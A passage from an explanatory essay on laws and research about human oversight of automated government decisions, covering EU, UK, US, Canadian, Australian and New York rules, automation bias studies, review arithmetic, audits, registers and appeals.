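If a decision is automated within the meaning of Article 22, the person can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". An Austrian case tested what this means after a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the judgment, reprinted by the legal database BAILII, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and disclosed a score showing very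 good credit standing, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the woman whose credit had been scored needed the formula, the value the firm had given her on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own. The Court of Justice of the EU put more weight on whether she could understand the explanation. According to its press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm had to explain which of her data it had used and how, and handing over an algorithm would not be enough. It might be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A firm that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

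A benefits office could follow this ruling by telling a claimant that she would have scored below the threshold if she had one registered address instead of three. If she has only ever had one address, she then knows which fact to dispute.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 to make clear that a solely automated decision can be permissible even if a person could have made it instead. The proposal was part of its "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify EU rules. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that an early draft from the member states appeared to have dropped the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports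 that talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original wording, though the negotiators could still change it.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 covers decision support as well as automated decisions. It classes some systems as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, and some used in policing, migration and the courts. Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence,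 training and authority, and to support them.

These duties make oversight possible but do not ensure that anyone exercises it. An overseer can know about automation bias and still defer to the machine, as reviewers have done in several experiments. For systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage, Article 14 also requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

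The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them when it adopted the AI part of the omnibus on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules. The 2024 text also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems they were already using comply.

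### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. The UK's amended text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* shows that they were not yet in force in late January 2026, but Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* now lists them as having replaced Article 22.

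Under the new articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Whoever applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Under the Information Commissioner's guidance on AI, which predates the new articles, reviewers should weigh up the system's recommendation, consider all the available data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to reject the recommendation. The Commissioner's office promised to revise its guidance after the Act passed, so the details may change. Ministers can also make regulations defining what counts as meaningful involvement, if both houses of Parliament approve.

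British law now allows most automated decisions if the organisation has a general legal basis for using the data and offers safeguards. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Only decisions that use sensitive data are still mostly prohibited. An agency that uses health records to decide disability claims automatically, for example, needs either explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contract or law that requires or permits the decision.

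### The United States and Canada

The president's budget office set the US rules for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. The memorandum requires minimum safeguards for high-impact systems, those whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and arrange suitable human oversight. They must give affected people access to timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system, unless they granted a waiver.

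The previous memorandum, M-24-10, covered a wider range of systems. According to *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026), it required public consultation, notice, monitoring, and human consideration and remedies for adverse decisions. Either memorandum can bind federal agencies, but neither gives citizens a right to sue or governs systems that states run for themselves, such as Michigan's MiDAS.

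Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to federal departments since 2019, and the government last revised it in June 2025. It covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them. Departments fill in a questionnaire that places each system at one of four impact levels, based partly on how reversible its effects are. Systems at the two lower levels may decide without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels. Like the four-question test, this approach takes reversibility into account, but it relies on departments to assess their own systems honestly.

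### Australia after Robodebt

The Robodebt commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, and the Australian government accepted the recommendation in principle. The government consulted on the framework between November 2024 and January 2025 but had not enacted one by the end of 2025. From 10 December 2026, under a narrower privacy reform of 2024, an organisation that uses personal information in automated decisions with significant effects must describe these decisions in its privacy policy. The duty also covers programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to a decision that a person makes. The public can learn from the policy that a system exists, but the duty does not give a claimant an explanation of her own case.

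Australia also replaced its Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024. The new tribunal has a panel for cases that raise important issues, and Parliament revived a council that looks for systemic problems in administrative decisions. These reforms address Robodebt's failure more directly than a duty to involve a person in every case would, because tribunal members had already rejected income averaging many times and the practice continued.

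Australian law has not settled how much a human must do before something counts as a decision. In *Pintarich*, a 2018 case, a tax officer entered information into a computer, which produced a letter that seemed to waive most of the interest on a man's tax debt if he paid a lump sum. The Federal Court held, by two to one, that the letter was not a binding decision because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching one, so the man could not rely on it. In social security, however, a statute treats a computer's decision as that of the department's head, even if the head has never heard of the case.

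### New York's protection of jobs

New York State's LOADinG Act began as an accountability bill and now mainly protects jobs. The most detailed account of this change is *New York’s LOADinG Act*, by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank that opposes the job protections. Legislators introduced the bill in June 2023 to make state agencies disclose their automated systems, assess their impact and subject certain uses to meaningful human review. The bill did not mention employment until 3 June 2024, three days before both houses passed it, when the sponsor added a ban on uses that caused state employees to lose their positions or transferred their existing duties to a machine.

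Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2024. New York governors often sign bills on the understanding that the legislature will soon amend them, and they negotiate the amendments largely in private. An amendment in February 2025 removed accountability rules before they took effect. Both houses restored the rules in June, and Hochul signed that act in December. In February 2026 another amendment repealed the restored rules, narrowed a disclosure requirement and extended the job protections to local government employees. An earlier ban on assigning future work to machines was also dropped during these changes.

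The wording of the 2024 act supports this account of what New York lost. The act allowed automated systems to help deliver public assistance, or to materially affect people's rights or welfare, only under continuing human review. The reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limits, be trained to use it, and have the authority to change its decisions.

Two of the Manhattan Institute's conclusions go too far. It writes that the accountability requirements "have since been repealed", but its own timeline shows that the last amendment narrowed disclosure without abolishing it. It also claims that the law prevents almost any gain in productivity, but the ban concerns transferring existing duties, and a caseworker who uses software to find a document faster still does her own job. The Institute is right, however, that an agency can break the law without dismissing anyone, for example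 by having a program sort claims that clerks used to sort.

The job protections may have survived because public employees have unions to defend them, while benefit claimants have no organisation of comparable strength.

### A refusal approved in 40 seconds

Suppose a program gives a housing benefit claim a fraud score of 82 out of 100 and recommends refusal. The official could open the claimant's file but looks only at the score, and approves the refusal after 40 seconds. At that speed she could get through 630 claims in a seven-hour day, compared with 21 if she spent 20 minutes on each file.

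The table assumes that each country's rules apply to the agency and that the program used no sensitive data.

| Rules | Does her approval count as human involvement? | Consequence for the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Probably not | Unlawful unless a law authorises automation and provides safeguards |
| EU, AI Act from December 2027 | The Act asks whether she was able to oversee the system | The agency may be in breach, but the Act does not cancel the refusal |
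| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Probably not | Can be lawful, but the claimant must be able to obtain human intervention |
| US, M-25-21 | The memorandum asks whether the score was a principal basis | Safeguards apply if it was, including an appeal when appropriate |
| Canada's directive | Formally yes | Her approval may be enough at the higher levels, and the lower levels require none |
| Australia's privacy reform | The reform does not depend on it | The privacy policy must describe such decisions |
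| New York's job protections | They do not depend on it | None, if she keeps her existing duties |

The problem is that the official saw nothing that could have led her to disagree with the score, and looking at it for ten minutes would not have told her more. Taking only 40 seconds does not by itself prove that she failed to judge the case. That would have been enough time if the claim form had shown that the applicant lived outside the city.

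The claimant may also struggle to prove that the decision was automated, because the refusal letter will probably have an official's name on it. Her right under the GDPR to an explanation of the system's logic depends on the decision being automated, so she may need the agency's records. These could show how long officials spent on each claim and whether they opened the files, which would be better evidence than an override rate. Article 86 of the AI Act avoids this difficulty by letting people ask what part a high-risk system played in a significant decision about them, even if a person made the decision.

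The EU rules also give an agency a reason to keep an official whose only job is to approve the system's decisions with a click. If a court accepts her approval as human involvement, the agency avoids the ban on automated decisions without paying anyone to read the files. The scholar Ben Green has criticised oversight rules more generally for giving this kind of false reassurance.

### Drafting and policy advice

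Almost all of these rules protect people from decisions about them as individuals. They do much less to regulate software that drafts a law, summarises a public consultation or advises a minister. If a European town adopted chatbot-drafted fees as Kingsland did, Article 22 would not apply to the drafting, because the ordinance would not be a decision about any particular person. Canada's directive likewise covers decisions about the government's clients, not advice on policy.

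The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that help judges research and interpret the law, but not systems that draft legislation. The Act requires a label on some machine-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A town could probably claim this exemption if its water superintendent had read the draft, even if nobody had chosen the fees in it.

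M-25-21 comes closer to covering machine-drafted regulations, because its definition of high-impact systems is not limited to those used in decisions about individuals. If a draft by Gemini set how often railways must inspect their brakes, that draft could be a principal basis for a binding safety decision. But the agency decides whether its own systems are high-impact, and it could say that its officials had adopted the rule for their own reasons. The main protection would then be the ordinary rulemaking procedure.

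There are reasons to treat advice differently. Ministers have always been free to take it from whomever they like, and legislators may vote for a bill without reading it. A duty to review every sentence a chatbot contributes to a policy paper would be almost impossible to enforce. But the right to challenge an individual decision doesn't help someone who objects to the rule behind it. If the city of Kingsland had charged a property owner $50 instead of $25 to register a device, she could have appealed, but she couldn't have appealed on the ground that ChatGPT had invented the annual charge.

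Abiri argues that people are more likely to accept AI's power if recognised public institutions make its rules, give reasons that people can understand and offer a real chance to challenge the result. A vote by Kingsland's council met the first condition, at least formally, but the council had no reasons to give for the fees. Abiri also cites a warning by the legal scholars Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron that agencies may make rules by adjusting a model instead of consulting the public. The US immigration authorities did much the same when they altered their detention risk tool in 2017. A right to human review would let each detainee contest her own detention, but it would not give her or Congress a say in how the authorities set the tool.

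## What effective human oversight would take

Most laws on automated government rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines whether people can do this. Green, who also ran the bail and loan experiments with Chen, reviewed 41 documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about risk scores in American criminal justice and child protection. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress officials' discretion to disagree with it, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

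Green found little evidence that people can do what any of these policies expect. A ban on solely automated decisions encourages token approvals. Discretion helps only if officials override the algorithm in the right cases, and most research suggests they don't. London police testing live facial recognition believed its matches about three times as often as the matches were correct. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

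He also objects that a promise of human review makes a poor system look safe and shifts the blame to junior staff. In Detroit, for example, police arrested a man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer, but its leaders had chosen to use the software.

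Green's verdict on reviewers is a little too harsh, since the staff in Allegheny County and the judge in Dane County rejected some bad recommendations. But most of the research he surveys supports his verdict, and an agency can't assume its own staff will do as well.

He therefore proposes institutional oversight, which means control of a whole system by bodies that can approve, audit, correct or stop it. An agency would have to publish its reasons for using an algorithm and evidence that people can oversee it. The agency could not start using the algorithm until the public or an elected body had approved.

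*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticises the phrase "human in the loop", which usually describes a person who must approve each decision before it takes effect. Engineers meant an actual loop, in which a remotely controlled machine sends information to its operator and the operator sends commands back. But an official who approves a benefits decision usually gets no feedback on whether it was right. The paper uses "humanwashing", modelled on "greenwashing", for language that uses human involvement to make a system look good while hiding its drawbacks. It contains no new data, but it suggests two useful questions to ask of any agency: what effect does the person have, and what evidence shows it?

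### Four conditions for an effective overseer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk. To avert a risk, a person must have an action available that would avert it (causal power). She must also know about the risk and the action (epistemic access), be able to decide on the action and carry it out (self-control), and want to do so (fitting intentions).

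The table applies these conditions to an office that reviews benefit decisions.

| Condition | What the workplace must provide | How an office can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Overrides that take effect before any money stops | The official opens the case after the payment has ended |
| Epistemic access | The original file, the system's error rate and examples of its past mistakes | She sees only a score, or a summary by the same program |
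| Self-control | A caseload she can actually read, breaks and some other work | She approves 600 similar cases a day |
| Fitting intentions | Equal paperwork for accepting and overriding, and no target based on speed alone | Her manager counts only closed cases |

An official can meet one condition and still fail another. Prison staff in Catalonia, for example, can change the ratings of RisCanvi, a program that estimates whether inmates will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that staff disagree with the program only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The program doesn't show staff the 18% figure. The ratings may still be useful, since low-risk inmates may reoffend even less often, but someone who knew the figure would be less likely to treat a high rating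 as a prediction that the inmate will reoffend.

Sterz and colleagues point out that a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is also morally responsible for the outcome. Agencies can therefore test their oversight by asking whether it would be fair to blame an official for missing an error. If it would be unfair because she had no file or no time, she was not an effective safeguard. People seem to sense this. In an experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with a drone crash than participants who had one.

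Whether overseers have the right intentions depends partly on their job. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must hire the best candidates and also check the hiring software for unfairness, two duties that can conflict. An official who must clear a backlog and also check the program that clears it has the same problem, so the agency should have someone else check the program. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that people are more likely to have the right intentions if they find the work motivating.

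Telling officials how much depends on their decisions is a poor substitute for these changes. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) found that higher stakes made people take longer to decide but did not make them significantly better at telling good AI advice from bad. If anything, they deferred more to the AI when it was wrong.

### The arithmetic of review

Sterz and colleagues say that effectiveness is a matter of degree but leave open how much is enough. A calculation can answer part of this question. Suppose a program makes 10,000 recommendations, 5% of them wrong, and an official reviews them all. She catches 30% of the wrong ones but also overturns 2% of the right ones.

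| | Wrong recommendations | Right recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Before the review | 500 | 9,500 |
| Overturned by the official | 150 | 190 |
| Wrong decisions afterwards | 350 | 190 |

The agency ends up with 540 wrong decisions instead of 500, so it would have done better without her.

A catch rate of 30% is an assumption, but it is close to what one study found. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When an AI gave them the wrong label, tutors reached the right answer about 34% of the time and members of the public about 25%. Officials might do much better if they know their claimants, or worse if they see only a score.

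To find out when review helps, let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, h the share of wrong ones the reviewer catches, and f the share of right ones she overturns. She removes h × e errors per case and adds f × (1 − e). Review reduces the number of errors only if the first quantity is larger, which means

h/f > (1 − e)/e.

In the example, h/f is 0.30/0.02, or 15, but it would have to exceed 19. If the official kept overturning 2% of the right recommendations, she would have to catch more than 38% of the wrong ones.

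The next table keeps her performance the same and changes only the quality of the program.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | h/f must exceed | Errors before review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 2,000 | 1,560 |
| 10% | 9 | 1,000 | 880 |
| 5% | 19 | 500 | 540 |
| 1% | 99 | 100 | 268 |

A reviewer who improves a bad program's decisions therefore makes a good program's decisions worse. Beyond the arithmetic, Wilson and colleagues cite evidence for this pattern from Vaccaro and others' review of more than a hundred studies. Combining people with AI produced worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better than people, but produced gains when it wasn't.

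Real reviewers would perform differently with different programs. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people who search X-ray images find a smaller share of threats when threats are rare, but also raise fewer false alarms. If officials behave similarly, both h and f will fall as a program makes fewer errors. The ratio between them could rise or fall, so an agency has to measure it.

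Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. Suppose all 10,000 recommendations are to refuse a benefit. The official then corrects 150 wrongful refusals but adds 190 wrongful payments. If a wrongful refusal does more than 1.27 times as much harm as a wrongful payment (190/150), the review is worthwhile even though it increases the number of errors. Most people would probably say a wrongful refusal is at least that much worse. If the recommendations were all to grant the benefit, the same review would wrongly refuse 190 people to stop 150 wrongful payments. This is a further reason to let a program grant claims by itself but send likely refusals to a person.

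Reviewing the 10,000 recommendations at three minutes each also takes the official 500 hours, or three hours and 20 minutes for each error she catches. In those 500 hours she could instead read 1,500 files for 20 minutes each.

### Judging before seeing the advice

One way to raise h is to have officials judge a case before they see the recommendation. Agudo and colleagues tested this with 150 people in Spain, who judged three criminal cases from witness statements. A supposed AI system, whose answers the researchers had written, rated the probability that each defendant was guilty. In the last case, its rating contradicted the witnesses, and 66.2% of participants who judged before seeing the rating were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first. In the other two cases, where the AI was right, the order had the opposite effect. Only 35.1% of those who judged first got both cases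 right, compared with 63.2% of those who saw the rating first.

The people who had judged first then saw the wrong rating and could confirm or change it. Only 43.2% gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the other group at the same step, a difference that could be due to chance. Few people in either group accepted the wrong rating outright, but 67 of the 150 chose a "medium" probability of guilt, apparently unsure whether to believe the witnesses or the machine.

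Agudo and colleagues ran a second experiment with 260 people, who scored guilt from 0 to 100. When the evidence pointed to innocence but the AI's rating pointed to guilt, the average score was 18.1 among people who judged first and 28.2 among those who had already seen the rating. Judging first produces a better independent opinion when the AI is wrong, but people may abandon that opinion once they see the AI's rating. An agency should therefore record the official's first judgement and, if it differs from the AI's, have a colleague review the file. None of the participants were judges or officials, so an agency should also test the method on its own staff.

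The main drawback is the time it takes for someone to read every file properly. At 20 minutes each, 10,000 files would take more than 3,300 hours. That may be reasonable for decisions to remove children from their parents, but not for renewing parking permits.

### Planting errors

According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, many airports keep screeners alert by projecting pictures of weapons onto the X-ray images of real bags. This makes threats seem less rare, gives screeners frequent feedback, and lets the airport measure how many they catch.

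In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on 102 students, who searched for a T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary screens contained a T. When the researchers added 50 screens that gave feedback and contained a T at least half the time, the students found more of the rare Ts on the ordinary screens and raised no more false alarms. They spent about 8% longer on screens without a T. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, students improved mainly at finding the kind that the researchers had planted more often.

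A benefits office could add invented claims, each with a wrong recommendation, to an official's caseload. The claims would have to be invented so that no real person received a wrong decision. If the office planted 50 and she caught 15, it could estimate her catch rate at 30%, give or take 13 percentage points. But the limit that Becker and colleagues found would probably matter more in casework than in a search for letters on a screen. An office can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of. Robodebt's managers would have been unlikely to plant a debt based on averaged income, because they treated such debts as correct.

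Becker and colleagues also list measures that had failed or given mixed results in earlier research. Making people wait before they answered did not solve the problem of rare targets, which suggests that a minimum review time would not be enough by itself. Having a second person repeat the search helped in some experiments but not in others, a reason for caution about the AI Act's requirement that two people confirm certain identifications.

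### Auditing a sample

A random audit estimates how often decisions are wrong instead of trying to correct every case. An auditor picks cases at random, reads each file in full without relying on the program, and works out what the decision should have been. If she checks 400 of the 10,000 cases and finds 20 errors, she can estimate the error rate at 5%, give or take about 2 points. At 20 minutes a file, the audit takes 133 hours, roughly a quarter of the time needed for the three-minute review of every case.

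Those 20 errors are a small part of the 500, but they may have a common cause. If the program has misread the same rule each time, the agency can correct the program and reopen every case the mistake affected. An official who reviewed cases one at a time might fix 150 of them without noticing the pattern. A random sample also includes people the program did not flag, whom fraud investigators would miss.

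Random audits often miss rare faults. If a mistake affects one claim in 1,000, a random sample of 400 claims has a 67% chance of missing it (0.999⁴⁰⁰). An agency should therefore take larger samples from the groups that an error could hurt most, such as people who are about to lose their whole income. Some honest people will be audited only because their claims were sampled, and the auditor should not delay their payments in the meantime.

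### Sending only the uncertain cases to people

The agency could instead let the program decide the easy cases and give people the rest. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, a method in which a program proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has one answer, the program's decision stands, and if it has several, a person picks one. For certain tasks, this has made people and programs together more accurate than when the person could choose any answer.

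Suppose that 300 of the program's 500 errors fall among the 1,000 cases with its lowest confidence scores. The error rate in these cases is 30%, so h/f need only exceed 2.3. An official who catches 30% of the errors and overturns 2% of the right answers now removes 90 errors and adds 14.

| Arrangement | Wrong decisions out of 10,000 | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 500 | 0 |
| Three-minute review of every case | 540 | 500 |
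| Three-minute review of the 1,000 least certain cases | 424 | 50 |

With the 450 hours she saves, she could spend far longer on each of the 1,000 cases, and would probably catch more.

However, this arrangement leaves 200 errors that nobody sees, because the program was confident and wrong. Coded rules are the extreme case. Robodebt's formula gave an exact answer every time and no sign of doubt. The probability in conformal prediction is also an average, so the program can be wrong much more often about a small group of people. An agency that uses this method still needs random audits of the confident decisions. In the European Union it also needs a law that authorises the 9,000 automated decisions.

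### Whether to use a system at all

These remedies help officials catch errors, but they don't help if the system has the wrong aim. Green argues that better reviewers may even make matters worse, because an unjust system becomes harder to criticise once it makes fewer mistakes. He wants governments to ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police. For other uses, he asks how much discretion the decision needs and whether tests have shown the algorithm to be reliable.

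| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm not shown to be reliable | Mostly or only people | Only people |
| Algorithm shown to be reliable | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people |

In the table cells marked "mostly" people, the algorithm may assist them only if research shows that it improves their decisions. The decisions in the bottom left corner are close to routine administration, and Green accepts that too much human involvement there could make them worse.

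He would also require agencies to test how people work with an algorithm before adopting it, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the officials who would use it. This is sensible but expensive. Even the Dane County trial was too small to show whether the recommendations helped, and a city the size of Kingsland could not run anything comparable. A national body could test the products that many small governments buy and publish the results, although officials in different towns may use the same product differently.

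Green's scheme, like the cancellation of Smart Check, can be criticized for holding algorithms to a standard that unaided officials have never had to meet. Green replies that governments can refuse an algorithm and still improve officials' decisions in other ways. That is true, but his scheme still places the burden of proof only on the new system. A fairer rule would require the agency to publish the same figures for its officials.

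An approved system needs other controls as well, and some of them suit routine decisions better than the setting of values.

| Control | Where it fits best | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by an elected body | Aims, thresholds and penalties, which set values | Legislators' time |
| Published register | Both kinds of decision | Staff time to keep entries full and current |
| Independent audit | Routine decisions, which usually have a right answer | Experts with access to the records |
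| Funded appeals | Disputed facts and losses that are hard to reverse | Advisers, tribunals and payments during the appeal |
| Expiry dates | Aims and thresholds, because circumstances change | Repeated evaluation |
| Manual alternative | Routine decisions that software makes alone | Trained staff who stay in practice |

### Approving aims and thresholds

Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a procedure that Green considers a model for local government. Under a 2018 ordinance, a city department that wants to use surveillance technology must first give the city council a public report on how the technology would be used, its effects and the rules governing it. The council discusses the report at an open meeting and then approves or rejects the plan. Green suggests that state and federal agencies use the procedure they already follow for regulations, which includes public notice, comments and a published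 justification.

A council could set a threshold in plain terms by letting investigators check up to four blameless applicants to find one faulty application. Under the threshold formula given earlier, a needless investigation counts as a quarter as harmful as a missed case, so the agency should investigate when the probability of an error is above 20%. Analysts can then find the score that corresponds to 20% and change it if the applicants change, without asking the council again, but they would need its permission to change the four-to-one ratio. Such a rule would have stopped the US immigration authorities from quietly making their detention tool stricter in 2017.

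Approval can fail in several ways. Legislators may vote for something without noticing a choice it contains, as Kingsland's council did with the water fees. They may hear of a project too late to change its aim, as happened in Amsterdam. They may also understand the choice and still make a bad one. The Dutch parliament itself passed the harsh childcare benefit law, so its approval of the tax authority's software would not have protected the parents.

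### Registers and independent audits

Many Dutch cities publish registers of their algorithms because outsiders can't question a system they have never heard of. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines an unnamed Dutch municipality's register entry for Avola, a program that applies coded welfare rules and advises caseworkers on who is eligible. The researchers worked with four municipal employees, two people from an ombudsman's office and two from civil society groups.

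The entry says that the municipality has assessed Avola's effects on privacy and fundamental rights, but doesn't give the findings. The municipality let the researchers read the rights assessment. They saw no evidence of violations, but the answer to a question about measuring errors was that the errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". The municipality therefore had no recorded value for e, and without one it can't tell whether its caseworkers' review does more good than harm.

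The entry also states that a caseworker makes the final decision. One participant objected that it leaves out the conditions in which she decides, such as how much time she has or how hard it is to justify disagreeing. Complaints go back to the caseworker who handled the case, and de Troya and colleagues think it possible that nobody examines them together. If so, a faulty rule could keep producing complaints that look unrelated, much as happened with appeals under Robodebt. The aldermen, the local politicians who approve or reject such systems, have to rely on what staff tell them about the assessments.

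The study had eight participants, none of them a caseworker or a claimant, so it can show what one entry leaves out but not how well Avola works. Rotterdam's auditors found a similar problem in 2024, concluding that it was unclear whom that city's register was for. Registers can still be useful inside government, because filling one in forces an agency to list its systems and think about their risks. To help people outside government, an entry should give the error rate, the override rate, the threshold and the assessments themselves. Few claimants would read it, but journalists, ombudsmen and advice workers could.

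Auditors can check more than a register shows if they can see the records. They can compare a program's routine decisions with the law. They can also check that the agency is using the threshold the council approved, though they can't say whether the council chose well. An auditor who depends on the agency's own account is easy to mislead, and a senior official misled the Australian ombudsman during the 2017 inquiry into Robodebt. Auditors also usually lack the power to stop a system. Denmark's auditors warned about EFI, the debt collection system, years before the tax authority shut it down. A law could require the agency to suspend a system if an auditor found an error rate above a limit the legislature had set in advance.

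### Appeals, expiry dates and manual work

An appeal lets claimants have a person look at their individual cases, but Green points out that they have to ask for it after the decision has harmed them. Many people don't know how to appeal or can't afford to. Suppose that a tenth of 500 wrongly refused claimants appeal, and that the tribunal corrects four-fifths of those refusals. Only 40 people would get their money. If free advisers persuaded half of the 500 to appeal, 200 would get it at the same success rate. The government could also keep paying a benefit until the appeal is over, so that the agency rather than the claimant bears the cost of delay, though the government would lose some money to people whose appeals fail.

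Even generously funded appeals don't help people who don't realise that a decision was wrong. To help them, the tribunal would have to tell the agency when several people win on the same ground, which it had no duty to do during Robodebt. The agency would then have to check all similar cases.

With an expiry date, permission to use a system lapses after, say, three years unless the elected body renews it. To get it renewed, the agency has to show how many errors the system makes, how many its reviewers catch, and whether the original aim still makes sense. Nobody has to prove that the system is bad to end it. Agencies may try to avoid the deadline, as some American ones may have done when they removed the high-impact label from their systems. An expiry date should therefore apply to every system that affects people's money or freedom, whatever the agency calls it.

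Renewal is only a formality if the agency can't go back to manual work, which Denmark found very hard after EFI. An agency could preserve some of the skill by having officials decide a random 2% of claims without seeing the program's answer. If it received 10,000 claims, officials would decide 200 of them, which would take about 67 hours at 20 minutes each. The agency could use the results as a random audit and as training data that the program had not selected, and officials would keep seeing ordinary claims as well as unusual ones.

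But the few people who do 67 hours of manual work could not suddenly take on the 3,300 hours that all the claims would need. If the program failed, most claimants would have to wait, or the agency would have to pay them provisionally and correct mistakes later. This choice determines who bears the consequences of the failure, so the elected body should make it when it first approves the system.
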